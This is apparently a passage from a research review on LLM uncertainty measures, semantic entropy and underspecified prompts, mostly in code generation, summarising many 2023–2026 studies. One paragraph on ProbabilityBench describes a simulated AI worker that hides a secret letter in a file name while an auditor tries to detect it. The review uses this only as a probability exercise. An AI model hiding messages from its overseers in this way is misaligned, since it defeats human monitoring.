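(1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ δ, and therefore k ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

The inequality reverses in the second step because log(1 − ε) is negative. Valentin and colleagues use this formula to decide how many pairs of programs to compare, and Richter and Papadakis use it for k programs in a single cluster.

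With δ at 5%, ten matching programs give ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. If each program had a greater chance than this of behaving differently, all ten would match less than 5% of the time. Rarer behaviours could easily go unseen. The table gives ε for other sample sizes.

| Matching programs | Largest chance of other behaviour not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
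| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The limit is roughly 3/k for k samples per prompt, so reaching 1% takes about 300 samples. This helps explain why Qwen3-32B seemed far less consistent on ambiguous MBPP tasks after 25 samples than after ten.

The confidence level applies to one prompt at a time. If a benchmark had 1,000 prompts and each program the model wrote had a 26% chance of behaving differently, about 50 prompts would still produce ten matching programs.

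The formula also requires fresh samples. To save money, Valentin and colleagues drew ten programs per task and reused them across the 1,000 inputs. The thousand comparisons estimate precisely how much those ten programs disagree, but they provide no more information than ten samples can about what else the model might write.

Extra samples cannot reveal a reading that the model never produces, even if it is the one the author had in mind. Three hundred matching programs would be strong evidence that the model consistently produces one behaviour for the inputs tried, but no evidence that the description has only one reading.

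### Why agreement is good evidence when one answer is right

Agreement can still be a useful sign of correctness if models are rarely both confident and wrong. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, made this argument precise for question answering. They compare p(y), the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning y, with p\*(y), the probability of y in the true distribution of answers. Their measure of total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, which is large when the model gives low probability to answers that are common in the true distribution. It splits into two parts:

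−Σ p\*(y) log p(y) = −Σ p\*(y) log p\*(y) + Σ p\*(y) log [p\*(y) / p(y)]

The middle expression, the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric uncertainty, which no model can reduce. The last expression, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic uncertainty. It measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two match.

If a question has one right answer, p\* gives that answer a probability of 1. The aleatoric uncertainty is then zero, and the epistemic uncertainty is −log p(right answer). High entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty in this case, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot put most of it on the right answer. For example, with three possible answers and an entropy of 1.30 bits, no answer can have a probability above about 0.64, so the epistemic uncertainty must be at least log₂(1/0.64), or about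 0.64 bits.

Low entropy does not guarantee a right answer, since the model may have put nearly all its probability on a wrong one. But each confident mistake adds a lot to the cross-entropy, so a model with a low average cross-entropy cannot make many of them. As an invented example, suppose a model averages 0.8 bits per question and gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.99 on 80% of questions. If one of these top answers is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.01, and that question contributes at least log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Confident mistakes can then make up at most 0.8/6.64, or about 12%, of all questions. That is about 15% of the confident answers, so at least about 85% of the confident answers are right.

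This explains why semantic entropy does well on trivia questions, but the argument has two weak points when the evidence is a small set of matching answers to a prompt that may be underspecified. Ten matching answers support a top probability of only about 0.74, not 0.99. At that level, the penalty for a mistake can be as low as 1.94 bits, so up to 51% of the confident answers in the same example could be wrong.

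The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole set of questions measured. If 12% of those questions were underspecified, the model could be confidently wrong on all of them and still meet the limit calculated for a top probability of 0.99. A good average is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles the prompts most likely to mislead it.

### Why a model's predictions cannot separate the two parts

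If several answers may be right, the same prediction can be perfect or badly wrong, depending on the true distribution of answers. Suppose a model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each. The table splits the model's uncertainty, in bits, under three possible true distributions.

| True distribution of A and B | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
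| 90% and 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model's distribution has an entropy of one bit in every row. In the top row it matches the truth exactly, while in the bottom row it spreads probability over more than one answer to a question that has only one right answer. Someone who sees only the model's answers cannot tell these two cases apart, however many answers they collect.

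Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds for any prediction p over K possible answers. If the true distribution equals p, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under p, the epistemic uncertainty is at least log K, because the lowest of K probabilities cannot exceed 1/K. Any score computed from p alone, such as semantic entropy or the number of clusters, has the same value in both cases.

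A confident prediction can be worse than an uncertain one. If A and B are equally common in the true distribution and the model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the epistemic uncertainty is 2.33 bits, even though the model's answers will nearly always agree with each other.

Adding other models does not solve the problem. Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much several models disagree. But if one model always answers A, another always answers B, and the true distribution is split equally between A and B, the models disagree as much as possible even though their average is exactly right.

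Tomov and colleagues note that if one knew in advance that all the answers were equally likely, low entropy would be a clear warning sign. The measures fail because in ordinary use nobody knows how many answers are right or whether they are equally likely.

They limit their study to questions that have several right answers by nature, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, and exclude questions that a clarification would settle. The algebra would also work if p\* stood for how often people who send a given prompt want each reading, but the result would then depend on whose intentions count. The aleatoric uncertainty could be high across everyone who might send the prompt, but it is zero for a single author with a definite intention. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that the usual definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty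 contradict each other in open-ended, interactive tasks. It treats ambiguity in the prompt, gaps in the model's knowledge and randomness in sampling as three separate sources of uncertainty. That division fits underspecified prompts better, because asking the user a question can remove only the ambiguity in the prompt.

### Tests on questions with several right answers

Testing the theory requires questions with a known p\*. Tomov and colleagues built two sets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553, and estimated p\* from how often English Wikipedia states each answer. They searched for passages containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer, then used a language model to check that each passage stated the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities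 of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

They then sampled 30 answers per question from each of six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each uncertainty measure by concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with higher measured uncertainty also has higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer, but only between 0.52 and 0.67 on the two new sets. The score for disagreement among three different models fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to between 0.50 and 0.60 on the new sets. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations also did worse on the new sets, though the proof does not cover these classifiers because they use more than p.

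The contrast grew with model size. As the Gemma 3 models increased from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, had zero entropy on most questions, even those with several right answers. Their distributions were also further from p\* than those of the untuned versions.

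These results depend on treating Wikipedia frequencies as the truth. A model that always answers "heat" to the fire triangle question has high epistemic uncertainty by this definition, yet its answer is acceptable to a person who asked for one component. Tomov and colleagues got similar results when they estimated p\* from two other text collections, so the choice of source matters little. But they concede that nobody has shown that models approach such frequencies as their training data grows. The low scores show that semantic entropy fails to track the distance from p\*, but they don't show that it fails to catch wrong answers.

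Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether uncertainty measures catch wrong answers, scoring each answer as right or wrong. Some of their questions need clarification. For example, the most common rock in the Earth's crust depends on whether one means the oceanic or the continental crust. Answers with higher semantic entropy were much more often wrong on unambiguous questions, but on ambiguous ones the error rate was similar at high and low entropy. The weakness that Tomov and colleagues found therefore does not come only from their demanding definition of error.

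Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that error prediction improved when they added a label for whether the question was ambiguous. This fits the theory, since the label adds information that the spread of answers lacks. Semantic entropy detected ambiguity poorly. On AmbigQA, from which Tomov and colleagues built AmbigQA\*, it separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B, while classifiers that read the model's internal state reached 0.71 to 0.73.

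*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, avoids estimating p\* by using simulated cases whose probabilities can be calculated exactly. In one simulation, an AI worker has a 50% chance of hiding a secret letter at a fixed place in a file name, which otherwise holds a random letter. An auditor knows only that the secret is one of eight letters. If the worker hid the secret, the letter in that place must be one of the eight. If not, the chance that it is one of the eight is 8 in 26. When the letter is one of the eight, the probability that the worker hid the secret is therefore 1 / (1 + 8/26), or about 0.76. Dai and colleagues compared the probabilities stated by 16 models with exact values like this one. They did not test the spread of sampled answers, but their method would allow a cleaner test of semantic entropy than Wikipedia counts do.

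### Whether these measures are only clustering

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the main uncertainty measures for language models are just unsupervised clustering, which means grouping data without labels for the correct groups. Semantic entropy and the graph measures plainly depend on grouping answers. Chen and colleagues also include P(True), which involves asking the model whether its own answer is true, because they found that the model's internal states form separate groups for high and low confidence.

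Chen and colleagues argue that measures of agreement among a model's answers capture how consistent the model is with itself and are "fundamentally blind to factual reality". Their conference slides give the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia three times in a row. The capital is Canberra, but the agreement makes the answer look trustworthy. Clustering programs have the same limitation, since they can measure how tightly their groups hold together but not whether the groups correspond to anything real.

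Their second complaint is that the measures depend on arbitrary settings and disagree with each other. When they listed the 10% of questions that each measure rated most uncertain for one model, the lists from semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15% of their entries. Two random lists of that length would share 10%. They also object that nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be, so researchers check the measures against whether answers are correct. For open-ended questions, researchers often use another fallible model to judge correctness.

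Their argument excludes classifiers trained on answers that people have marked right or wrong, because the labels bring in outside information. It also excludes ensembles of separately trained models, because these compare different models.

They consider the objection that an uncertainty measure should report what the model believes, so high confidence in a false belief is an accurate reading. They reply that such a measure is little use as a safeguard, and that researchers already judge these measures by whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. This reply is persuasive for a tool used to decide which answers to trust. For an underspecified prompt, though, a reliable reading of the model's default would be useful in itself, because the prompt's author could compare it with what they wanted.

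Another objection is that consistency predicts correctness well enough in practice. Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate averages such as AUROC and hide the confident mistakes that do the most harm. They propose measuring how many errors a method catches when it almost never raises a false alarm, and they want every method to pass tests in settings such as code, where a computer can check the answers.

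The experiment by Valentin and colleagues comes close to meeting that demand, and its results are better than "blind" suggests. Disagreement revealed about two-thirds of the tasks the model got wrong, without false alarms. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) reports an even stronger result from using agreement as a filter. The method runs several sampled programs, groups them by behaviour, and returns an answer only if the largest group is big enough. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the error rate among returned answers from about 65% to under 2%, but left some tasks unanswered. Agreement can therefore be strong evidence of correctness, even though the calculation uses no information about what is correct, because many of a model's mistakes vary from sample to sample.

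Consistent mistakes are the exception, and here the evidence supports Chen and colleagues. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each factual question at a temperature of 0.5 and compared them with the answer at temperature zero. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors were selected because their sampled answers did not vary in meaning.

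They also counted errors for nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore fail to reveal a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

Tan and colleagues suggest using a different model to look for these mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A classifier that read the internal states of both the answering model and a second model also detected self-consistent errors better than one that read only the first. This is encouraging for factual questions, where models have often learned different falsehoods. It may help less with an underspecified prompt, because two models can easily share the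 most obvious reading. The functional clustering study also points to this difficulty, since it traced the wrong programs that passed its filter to misinterpreted prompts.

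## Experiments that leave information out of the prompt

Researchers study how missing information affects answers by removing part of a clear prompt or making it vaguer, then scoring the new answers against the original task. Most of these experiments collect only one answer per prompt, at temperature zero, so they can show how often a model misses the intended task but not whether it would have interpreted the prompt differently on a second attempt.

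The experiments grew out of an older finding, called prompt sensitivity, that small changes in a prompt's wording or layout can change a model's answers. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) recounts some of the early results. In 2023, Mastropaolo and others reworded code descriptions for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, without changing their meaning, and its output changed in nearly half of cases. In 2024, Sclar and others found that formatting alone could shift accuracy by up to 76%. If the prompts never made the task clear, some of this variation may come from the prompts rather than from a defect in the models.

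### Flawed versions of clear programming tasks

Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 write an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version of each task in HumanEval and MBPP. Five researchers rated 85% of these versions as natural and found the intended flaw in 93%, and the team edited the rest by hand until they passed a second review. Seven models then wrote one program per prompt, and the team used the benchmarks' original tests to check whether each program was correct.

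MBPP task 14, for example, asks for the volume of a triangular prism. When the prompt left out the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. When the prompt described a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", the function calculated the area of a triangle and left out the distance.

The table gives the share of programs that passed, averaged over the seven models.

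| Version of the prompt | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

Contradictions lowered HumanEval scores by between 33.5 and 77.5 points, depending on the model. Much of this drop probably comes from the way GPT-4 wrote the contradictions. In one HumanEval task, the function must return the length of a string. The contradictory version changes this to the length "in string format", and the first line of the function also specifies text as the output. A program that follows this prompt returns the text "3" instead of the number 3, so it fails the original tests. The model may therefore have failed because it followed the altered prompt faithfully, rather than because the contradiction confused it.

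Some of the other rewrites don't fit their labels either. One task is to write a function that swaps capital and small letters. In the "ambiguous" version, letters that "normally stand tall now crouch" and the others do the reverse, which is oddly worded but has only one sensible reading. MBPP task 6 is to check whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. In the incomplete version, the task is only to check whether they differ, which is clear but calls for a different function. The losses of roughly 17 to 27 points for incomplete and ambiguous prompts therefore combine the effects of real underspecification, strange wording and changed tasks. Larbi and colleagues add that models may have memorised some of the original tasks, in which case any rewording could lower their scores.

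The failures were hard to notice without tests, because at least 95% of GPT-4's HumanEval programs ran without crashing, whichever version of the prompt it received. The share that ran but failed a test rose from 24% with the original prompts to 54% with incomplete ones, 65% with ambiguous ones and 89% with contradictory ones.

Larbi and colleagues also asked the models to sort 300 original and 300 flawed prompts into clear and unclear. The models' scores ran from −0.10 to 0.47 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect sorting and 0 is guessing. Most models recognised contradictions best and ambiguity worst. When asked what was wrong with a prompt, they nearly always gave an unclear or irrelevant explanation. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

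### Longer descriptions, where gains offset losses

A HumanEval prompt describes its task in about 231 characters on average, so a deletion can easily remove something that appears nowhere else. LiveCodeBench problems are longer, with a full description, a list of constraints, input and output formats, and worked samples. Akli and colleagues altered 164 HumanEval tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems in three ways, producing 3,651 prompts. The first alteration replaced precise terms and names with vaguer ones, the second removed a single constraint, and the third added typing errors and broken formatting. Ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote one program for each prompt.

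Removing a constraint lowered the average pass rate by 11.8 points on HumanEval but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. Stronger models were only slightly less affected on HumanEval, where GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each lost 9.7 points when a constraint was missing.

The small losses on LiveCodeBench are the net result of many changes in both directions. The table counts the programs across all ten models that were "fixed" (failed with the original prompt but passed with the altered one) and "broken" (the reverse). Akli and colleagues calculated the ratio of fixed to broken programs for each model, then averaged the ratios. The last column shows the share of originally passing programs that broke after the change, calculated from the models' pass rates.

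| Alteration | Benchmark | Fixed | Broken | Average ratio | Share of passing programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | HumanEval | 79 | 195 | 0.40 | 16% |
| Vaguer wording | LiveCodeBench | 411 | 430 | 0.99 | 17% |
| Constraint removed | HumanEval | 47 | 240 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Constraint removed | LiveCodeBench | 294 | 387 | 0.89 | 15% |

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy, since a long prompt often gives the same information twice. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The altered version leaves out "distinct positive" but still includes a sample in which n is 5, k is 4 and the answer is 18 (1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6). If repeats were allowed, five ones would give a smaller sum, so a careful reader can recover the missing words from the sample.

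Redundancy probably helps in cases like this, but the last column suggests that it isn't the main explanation. Vaguer wording broke about one in six passing programs on both benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, fixes to other programs offset these losses and kept the average score stable, largely because the models had failed about three-quarters of the problems with the original prompts, which left far more programs to fix. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4 failed only seven tasks with the original prompts, so even fixing all seven would not have made up for the 19 programs that broke when a constraint was missing.

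One of the gains comes from a problem about cities connected by roads, which asks for the shortest journey that visits every city. The roads form no loops, so driving out and back along every road would cover twice their total length. But the traveller does not have to return to the start, so one route between two cities needs to be driven only once. The best choice is the longest such route:

shortest journey = 2 × total road length − longest route between two cities

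Suppose roads of length 2, 3 and 4 all meet at one city, which fits the figures in the problem's sample. The total length is 9 and the longest route is 3 + 4 = 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. With the original prompt, the model's program subtracted the longest single road (4) instead of the longest route, which gives 14. When Akli and colleagues deleted the line stating that each road is between 1 and 10⁹ long, the model wrote a program that found the longest route by searching for the city farthest from its starting point and then for the city farthest from that one. This program passed.

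The deleted line does not affect which formula is right. Akli and colleagues think that the large limit, together with a warning about numbers too big to store, led the model to use a memorised shortcut. They examined 54 programs that Claude Sonnet 4 got right only after a constraint was removed. They concluded that the constraint had led to the wrong algorithm in 19 cases and to the wrong code for reading the input in 21.

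Chance could explain many of these gains, because almost any change to a prompt can lead a model to write a different program. Typing errors and formatting changes, which removed no constraint, together fixed about 296 programs and broke about 338 (the totals for all three alterations minus the LiveCodeBench counts in the table). Removing a constraint fixed almost exactly as many programs as those two alterations combined.

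Akli and colleagues also point to 47 cases in which at least two models did better on a problem and none did worse, which they take as a sign that the original wording was misleading, but chance would produce a similar pattern. If each model's gains had fallen on problems at random, two or more models would have improved on about 58 problems with vaguer wording and about 31 with a constraint removed. The actual numbers, including problems on which another model did worse, were 69 and 27. Akli and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and call for controlled experiments. Sampling the original and altered prompts many times would help distinguish the effect of misleading constraints from luck.

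### From a function's name to step-by-step instructions

Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, gradually increased the detail in the prompt. Their method, PartialOrderEval, uses 41 prompts for each problem. The shortest contains only the function's name and inputs, plus any code it needs. The fullest describes the solution step by step. The others are summaries of 10 to 200 words and versions of the fullest prompt with some paragraphs or sentences removed. They applied the method to HumanEval and to 120 scientific computing tasks from the ParEval benchmark, half of which require parallel code that divides the work between processors.

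Without any description, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% of the HumanEval tasks and 48% of the parallel tasks in ParEval. A function's name can reveal a lot about the task. For example, ParEval's "prefixSum" should return running totals. On HumanEval, the pass rate rose to 80% with a 50-word summary, 86% with 100 words and 92% with 200 words, the best result. The fullest prompt also gave 86%. On the parallel tasks, the pass rate was 80% with 200 words and 97% with the fullest prompt, compared with 67% for the benchmark's original prompts.

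Zi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the fullest prompts from the reference solutions, then revised them until Qwen2.5-Coder-14B passed at least 80% of the time. That model's high scores with the fullest prompts therefore partly reflect how the prompts were made. These prompts also explain how to solve the task, not just what it is, so the sustained rise in scores on the parallel tasks may come more from programming hints than from ruling out other interpretations. The HumanEval results are more informative about underspecification, because most of the gain came from the first 50 to 100 words, which is about enough to state a short task clearly.

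### Classification with and without instructions

Many studies of prompt sensitivity used short prompts modelled on those in the 2020 GPT-3 paper. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) suspected that these prompts caused much of the sensitivity. One of their minimal prompts is a film review followed by "My feedback to the film is", for the model to complete. The corresponding instruction prompts ask for the review's sentiment and list the two permitted labels. The researchers tested ten wordings of each kind on three text-classification datasets and four multiple-choice datasets. They used five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

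On the multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the ten minimal wordings but by only 2 to 3 points across the ten instruction wordings. Average accuracy was only about 3 points higher with the instructions.

Part of this difference may come from the choice of wordings. The instruction prompts for the multiple-choice questions all end with "Answer:", and nearly all ask for a single letter. The minimal prompts have more varied endings, such as "I think it is" and "Everything points to", and one adds nothing to the question. The ending matters because the main scoring method picks whichever label is most probable as the next token.

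With minimal prompts, the label probabilities were often tiny, ranging from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻³¹ for Llama 3.1 8B. Many ordinary words could follow "My feedback to the film is", but the scoring method compares only the two labels. Because both are very unlikely, a slight change in wording can easily reverse the result. Wordings that gave the labels higher probabilities also tended to give higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.34 for Llama 2 13B.

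Clear instructions did not always help. On AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics, every model was less accurate with them than with minimal prompts. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B were also less accurate with clear instructions on the other two text-classification datasets, and in several cases accuracy also varied more. Pecher and colleagues note that this happened mostly with base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, and that small or old models may struggle with longer prompts. This doesn't fully explain the AG News results, because instruction-trained models were also more accurate with minimal prompts there.

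Adding two solved examples per class to the prompt gave the most consistent improvement, with both minimal and instruction prompts. The examples show the allowed labels and the answer format, which the minimal prompts leave out. Calibration, which measures a model's bias toward certain labels when the input is empty and then corrects for it, helped somewhat less, and combining it with examples brought little further gain. Pecher and colleagues infer that both methods address the same problem.

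To see whether missing instructions affect more than the final output, they trained a classifier on each layer's internal activations to predict the correct label. If the model worked out the answer equally well with both kinds of prompt and only failed to express it when instructions were missing, the classifiers should be equally accurate with both. This was roughly true for film reviews and news topics, but on the multiple-choice datasets the classifiers were about 10 points less accurate with minimal prompts. Missing instructions therefore seem to affect how the model processes a question as well as how it words the answer. The evidence is indirect because a classifier trained on correct labels may pick up information that the model itself does not use.

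### Requirements that application prompts leave out

A developer's prompt for a travel adviser or a shop can omit dozens of small requirements, and no hidden test will catch them all. Yang and colleagues, whose stability results appeared earlier, also measured how often models meet such requirements without being told. They counted a requirement as met by default if at least 98% of outputs satisfied it, which happened in 41.1% of the cases where the prompt did not state the requirement. Leaving a requirement unstated lowered its success rate by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

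Models met 70.7% of formatting requirements, such as avoiding special characters, when the prompt left them out, but only 22.9% of requirements that apply in certain situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather. They also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, so developers often specify things a model would do anyway. The overall figure depends on the tasks and requirements chosen, and was 25.1% on two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning.

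Yang and colleagues, who published the study at the ACL conference in July 2026, summarise their results by saying that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changes. This claim combines the two stability results described earlier. The result for model updates counts falls in success rates. The two further tasks showed a similar pattern with smaller numbers, 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones. The result for prompt changes measures variation in both directions, so it doesn't show that outputs got worse. Unstated requirements are probably less stable because they rely on the model's defaults, which can change with each version.

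Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt lists many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of stating everything. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflict, such as keeping an explanation of code simple enough for a beginner and describing every library the code uses. Models also met some requirements less often without any obvious conflict, and GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples dropped by 81 percentage points.

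Stating a requirement still seems better than omitting it in most cases. On health advice and lesson planning, models met 78.5% of requirements when the prompt stated 19 of them, but only 59.5% of unstated requirements. Stating only some requirements can work better than stating them all. Yang and colleagues used a search program to choose which requirements to state for Llama 3.3 70B, and scored the outputs on all of them. The program dropped about half of the requirements, shortened the prompts by more than 40% and raised average accuracy by 3.8 points. Accuracy rose by 8.7 points for product descriptions, 1.9 for code explanations and 0.7 for travel advice.

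This kind of selection only works if the developer knows the requirements. Yang and colleagues estimate how many outputs someone must read to discover a missing requirement, using the same formula that gives the number of matching programs needed to rule out other behaviour. The probability that an output reveals the problem is the chance that the requirement applies, times the chance that the model violates it, times the chance that the reader notices the violation.

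If a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model violates it in half of those cases and the reader always notices, the chance of noticing a violation in any one output is 0.1. Someone would have to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one violation, and the developer would have to repeat this after every change to the model or the prompt.

### Sensitivity when the instructions are clear

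Pecher and colleagues conclude that underspecification is a primary cause of prompt sensitivity. Their multiple-choice results support this, as does Yang and colleagues' finding that models meet requirements much more consistently when the prompt states them. If underspecification were the only cause, though, harmless changes to a clear prompt should make no difference.

Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, tested this with prompts that explain the task, name the kind of answer expected and specify the output format. They kept the wording fixed and varied only the layout of labels such as "Question:" in three ways: with or without a space before the label, with or without a space after the colon, and in capitals or not. This gave eight versions of each prompt. The table shows the share of questions for which the eight answers were not all the same, for prompts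 with no examples and prompts with four.

| Task | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, four examples | Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | Llama 3.1 8B, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 7% | 4% | 10% | 51% |
| Science questions | 5% | 4% | 9% | 84% |
| True-or-false statements | 6% | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| School mathematics, with written reasoning | 13% | 5% | 75% | 37% |

A question can be unclear even when the instruction introducing it is clear. In one common-sense example, the question is what machines can do that humans cannot. GPT-4o chose flying, answering questions or performing work depending on the layout, and the best option is debatable. The mathematics problems are better evidence because each has a single correct number. GPT-4o still gave inconsistent answers to 13% of them when the prompt had no examples.

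Kang and colleagues also gave the true-or-false statements to three people. One never changed an answer, and another did so on 1.3% of the statements. The third changed answers on 16.3%, but this rose to 23.8% when the same layout appeared eight times, so lapses of attention are a more likely cause than the layout. Some of GPT-4o's inconsistency may also have causes other than spaces or capitals, because identical requests can produce different texts even at temperature zero.

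In Kang and colleagues' experiment, four examples made Llama 3.1 8B's answers much less consistent on everything except mathematics, and its accuracy on the science questions fell from 82% to 61%. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Pecher and colleagues, who tested the same model and found examples to be the most reliable remedy. The two studies used different numbers of examples and different output formats, so the benefit of examples probably depends on such details.

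The two studies also measure different things. If five answers in a hundred change from right to wrong and five others from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Accuracy can therefore vary by only 2 or 3 points across wordings even when a model changes its answer to one question in ten. On LiveCodeBench, for example, typing errors and formatting noise barely affected the average pass rate but reversed the result for about 6% of the programs.

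Unclear instructions can therefore explain much of the large variation in accuracy that Pecher and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters. They explain less of the variation in individual answers, some of which remains when the task is clear. Training does not easily remove this variation. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on all eight layouts, and when they tried 32 new ones, inconsistency rose from 18% to 21%. A change in a model's answer after a small edit is therefore weak evidence on its own that the prompt was underspecified.

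## Experiments that sample the same vague programming task many times

A model that misinterprets a task in one answer may interpret it correctly in the next. Researchers can check this by sampling many programs for the same description and running them. Some tools are based on the assumption that the programs will behave differently if the description is vague. ClarifyGPT uses these differences to decide when to ask the user a question, and SpecFix uses them to decide when to rewrite the description. Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption and found that it often fails.

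### Asking the user when programs disagree

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that if a model writes programs that behave differently for the same description, it is interpreting the description in different ways. The tool generates test inputs with the seed-and-mutate method described earlier, samples several programs and runs them on those inputs. If all the outputs match, it treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs. If they differ, it groups the programs by output and gives the model one from each group. The model identifies which part of the description led to the difference and writes questions about it. The tool adds the questions and the user's answers to the description, and the model writes a final program.

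The only instruction in one MBPP task is to "write a function to sort a list of elements". ChatGPT on its own wrote code that sorted the list in descending order and failed the tests. With ClarifyGPT, it first asked whether the order should be ascending or descending, and its code then passed. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that questions the user about every task, asked five questions about this one, including which programming language to use.

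In the main experiment, ClarifyGPT ran GPT-4 on the 427 tasks of an edited version of MBPP. It flagged 140 of them and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten programmers answered the questions, three per task. The pass rate rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-Engineer. If the whole gain came from the flagged tasks, their pass rate rose by about 30 percentage points.

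The programmers could see the tests and expected outputs while they answered, so their answers may have included details that an ordinary user would not think to mention. On average, about 82 of the 427 tasks still failed, and the overall pass rate does not show in how many of these the programs agreed and the tool asked nothing. The tool also needed sample questions to imitate. With a language model playing the user, GPT-4 reached 78.7% with three worked examples in its instructions and only 72.1% with none.

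### Rewriting the description

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpecFix, which does not consult the user but relies on the examples of inputs and outputs that many task descriptions contain. It samples 20 programs, sorts them into clusters, and computes semantic entropy and example consistency, which is the average share of the examples that the programs get right. If 12 programs pass both of two examples and the other 8 pass only one, example consistency is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8.

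SpecFix leaves the description unchanged if entropy is zero and every program passes every example. Otherwise it selects the largest cluster that passes all the examples. If no cluster does, the model corrects a program from the largest cluster until it passes. The model then compares the selected behaviour with the rejected behaviour and changes the description as little as possible so that it fits only the selected behaviour. SpecFix samples again and keeps the new wording only if both measures have improved. It tries up to three times.

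In one case the description read "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of the programs from the model DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of every letter before replacing the vowels, as the example required. The other 90% changed the case of only the consonants, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong behaviour. SpecFix added the word "Additionally" between the two instructions, and all the programs generated from the revised description were correct.

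Jia and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add tests to the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. SpecFix changed 24% of the descriptions. The pass rate rose by an average of 15 points on the changed tasks and 3.6 points overall.

Most of this benefit seems to come from the examples. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, reducing entropy alone improved the pass rate by 0.9%, improving example consistency alone by 4.2%, and doing both by 6.8%, all relative to the original rate. More consistent programs were usually no more correct. When GPT-4o changed 120 descriptions in MBPP+, entropy fell on about 103 of them, but the pass rate rose on only about 31 and fell on about 17.

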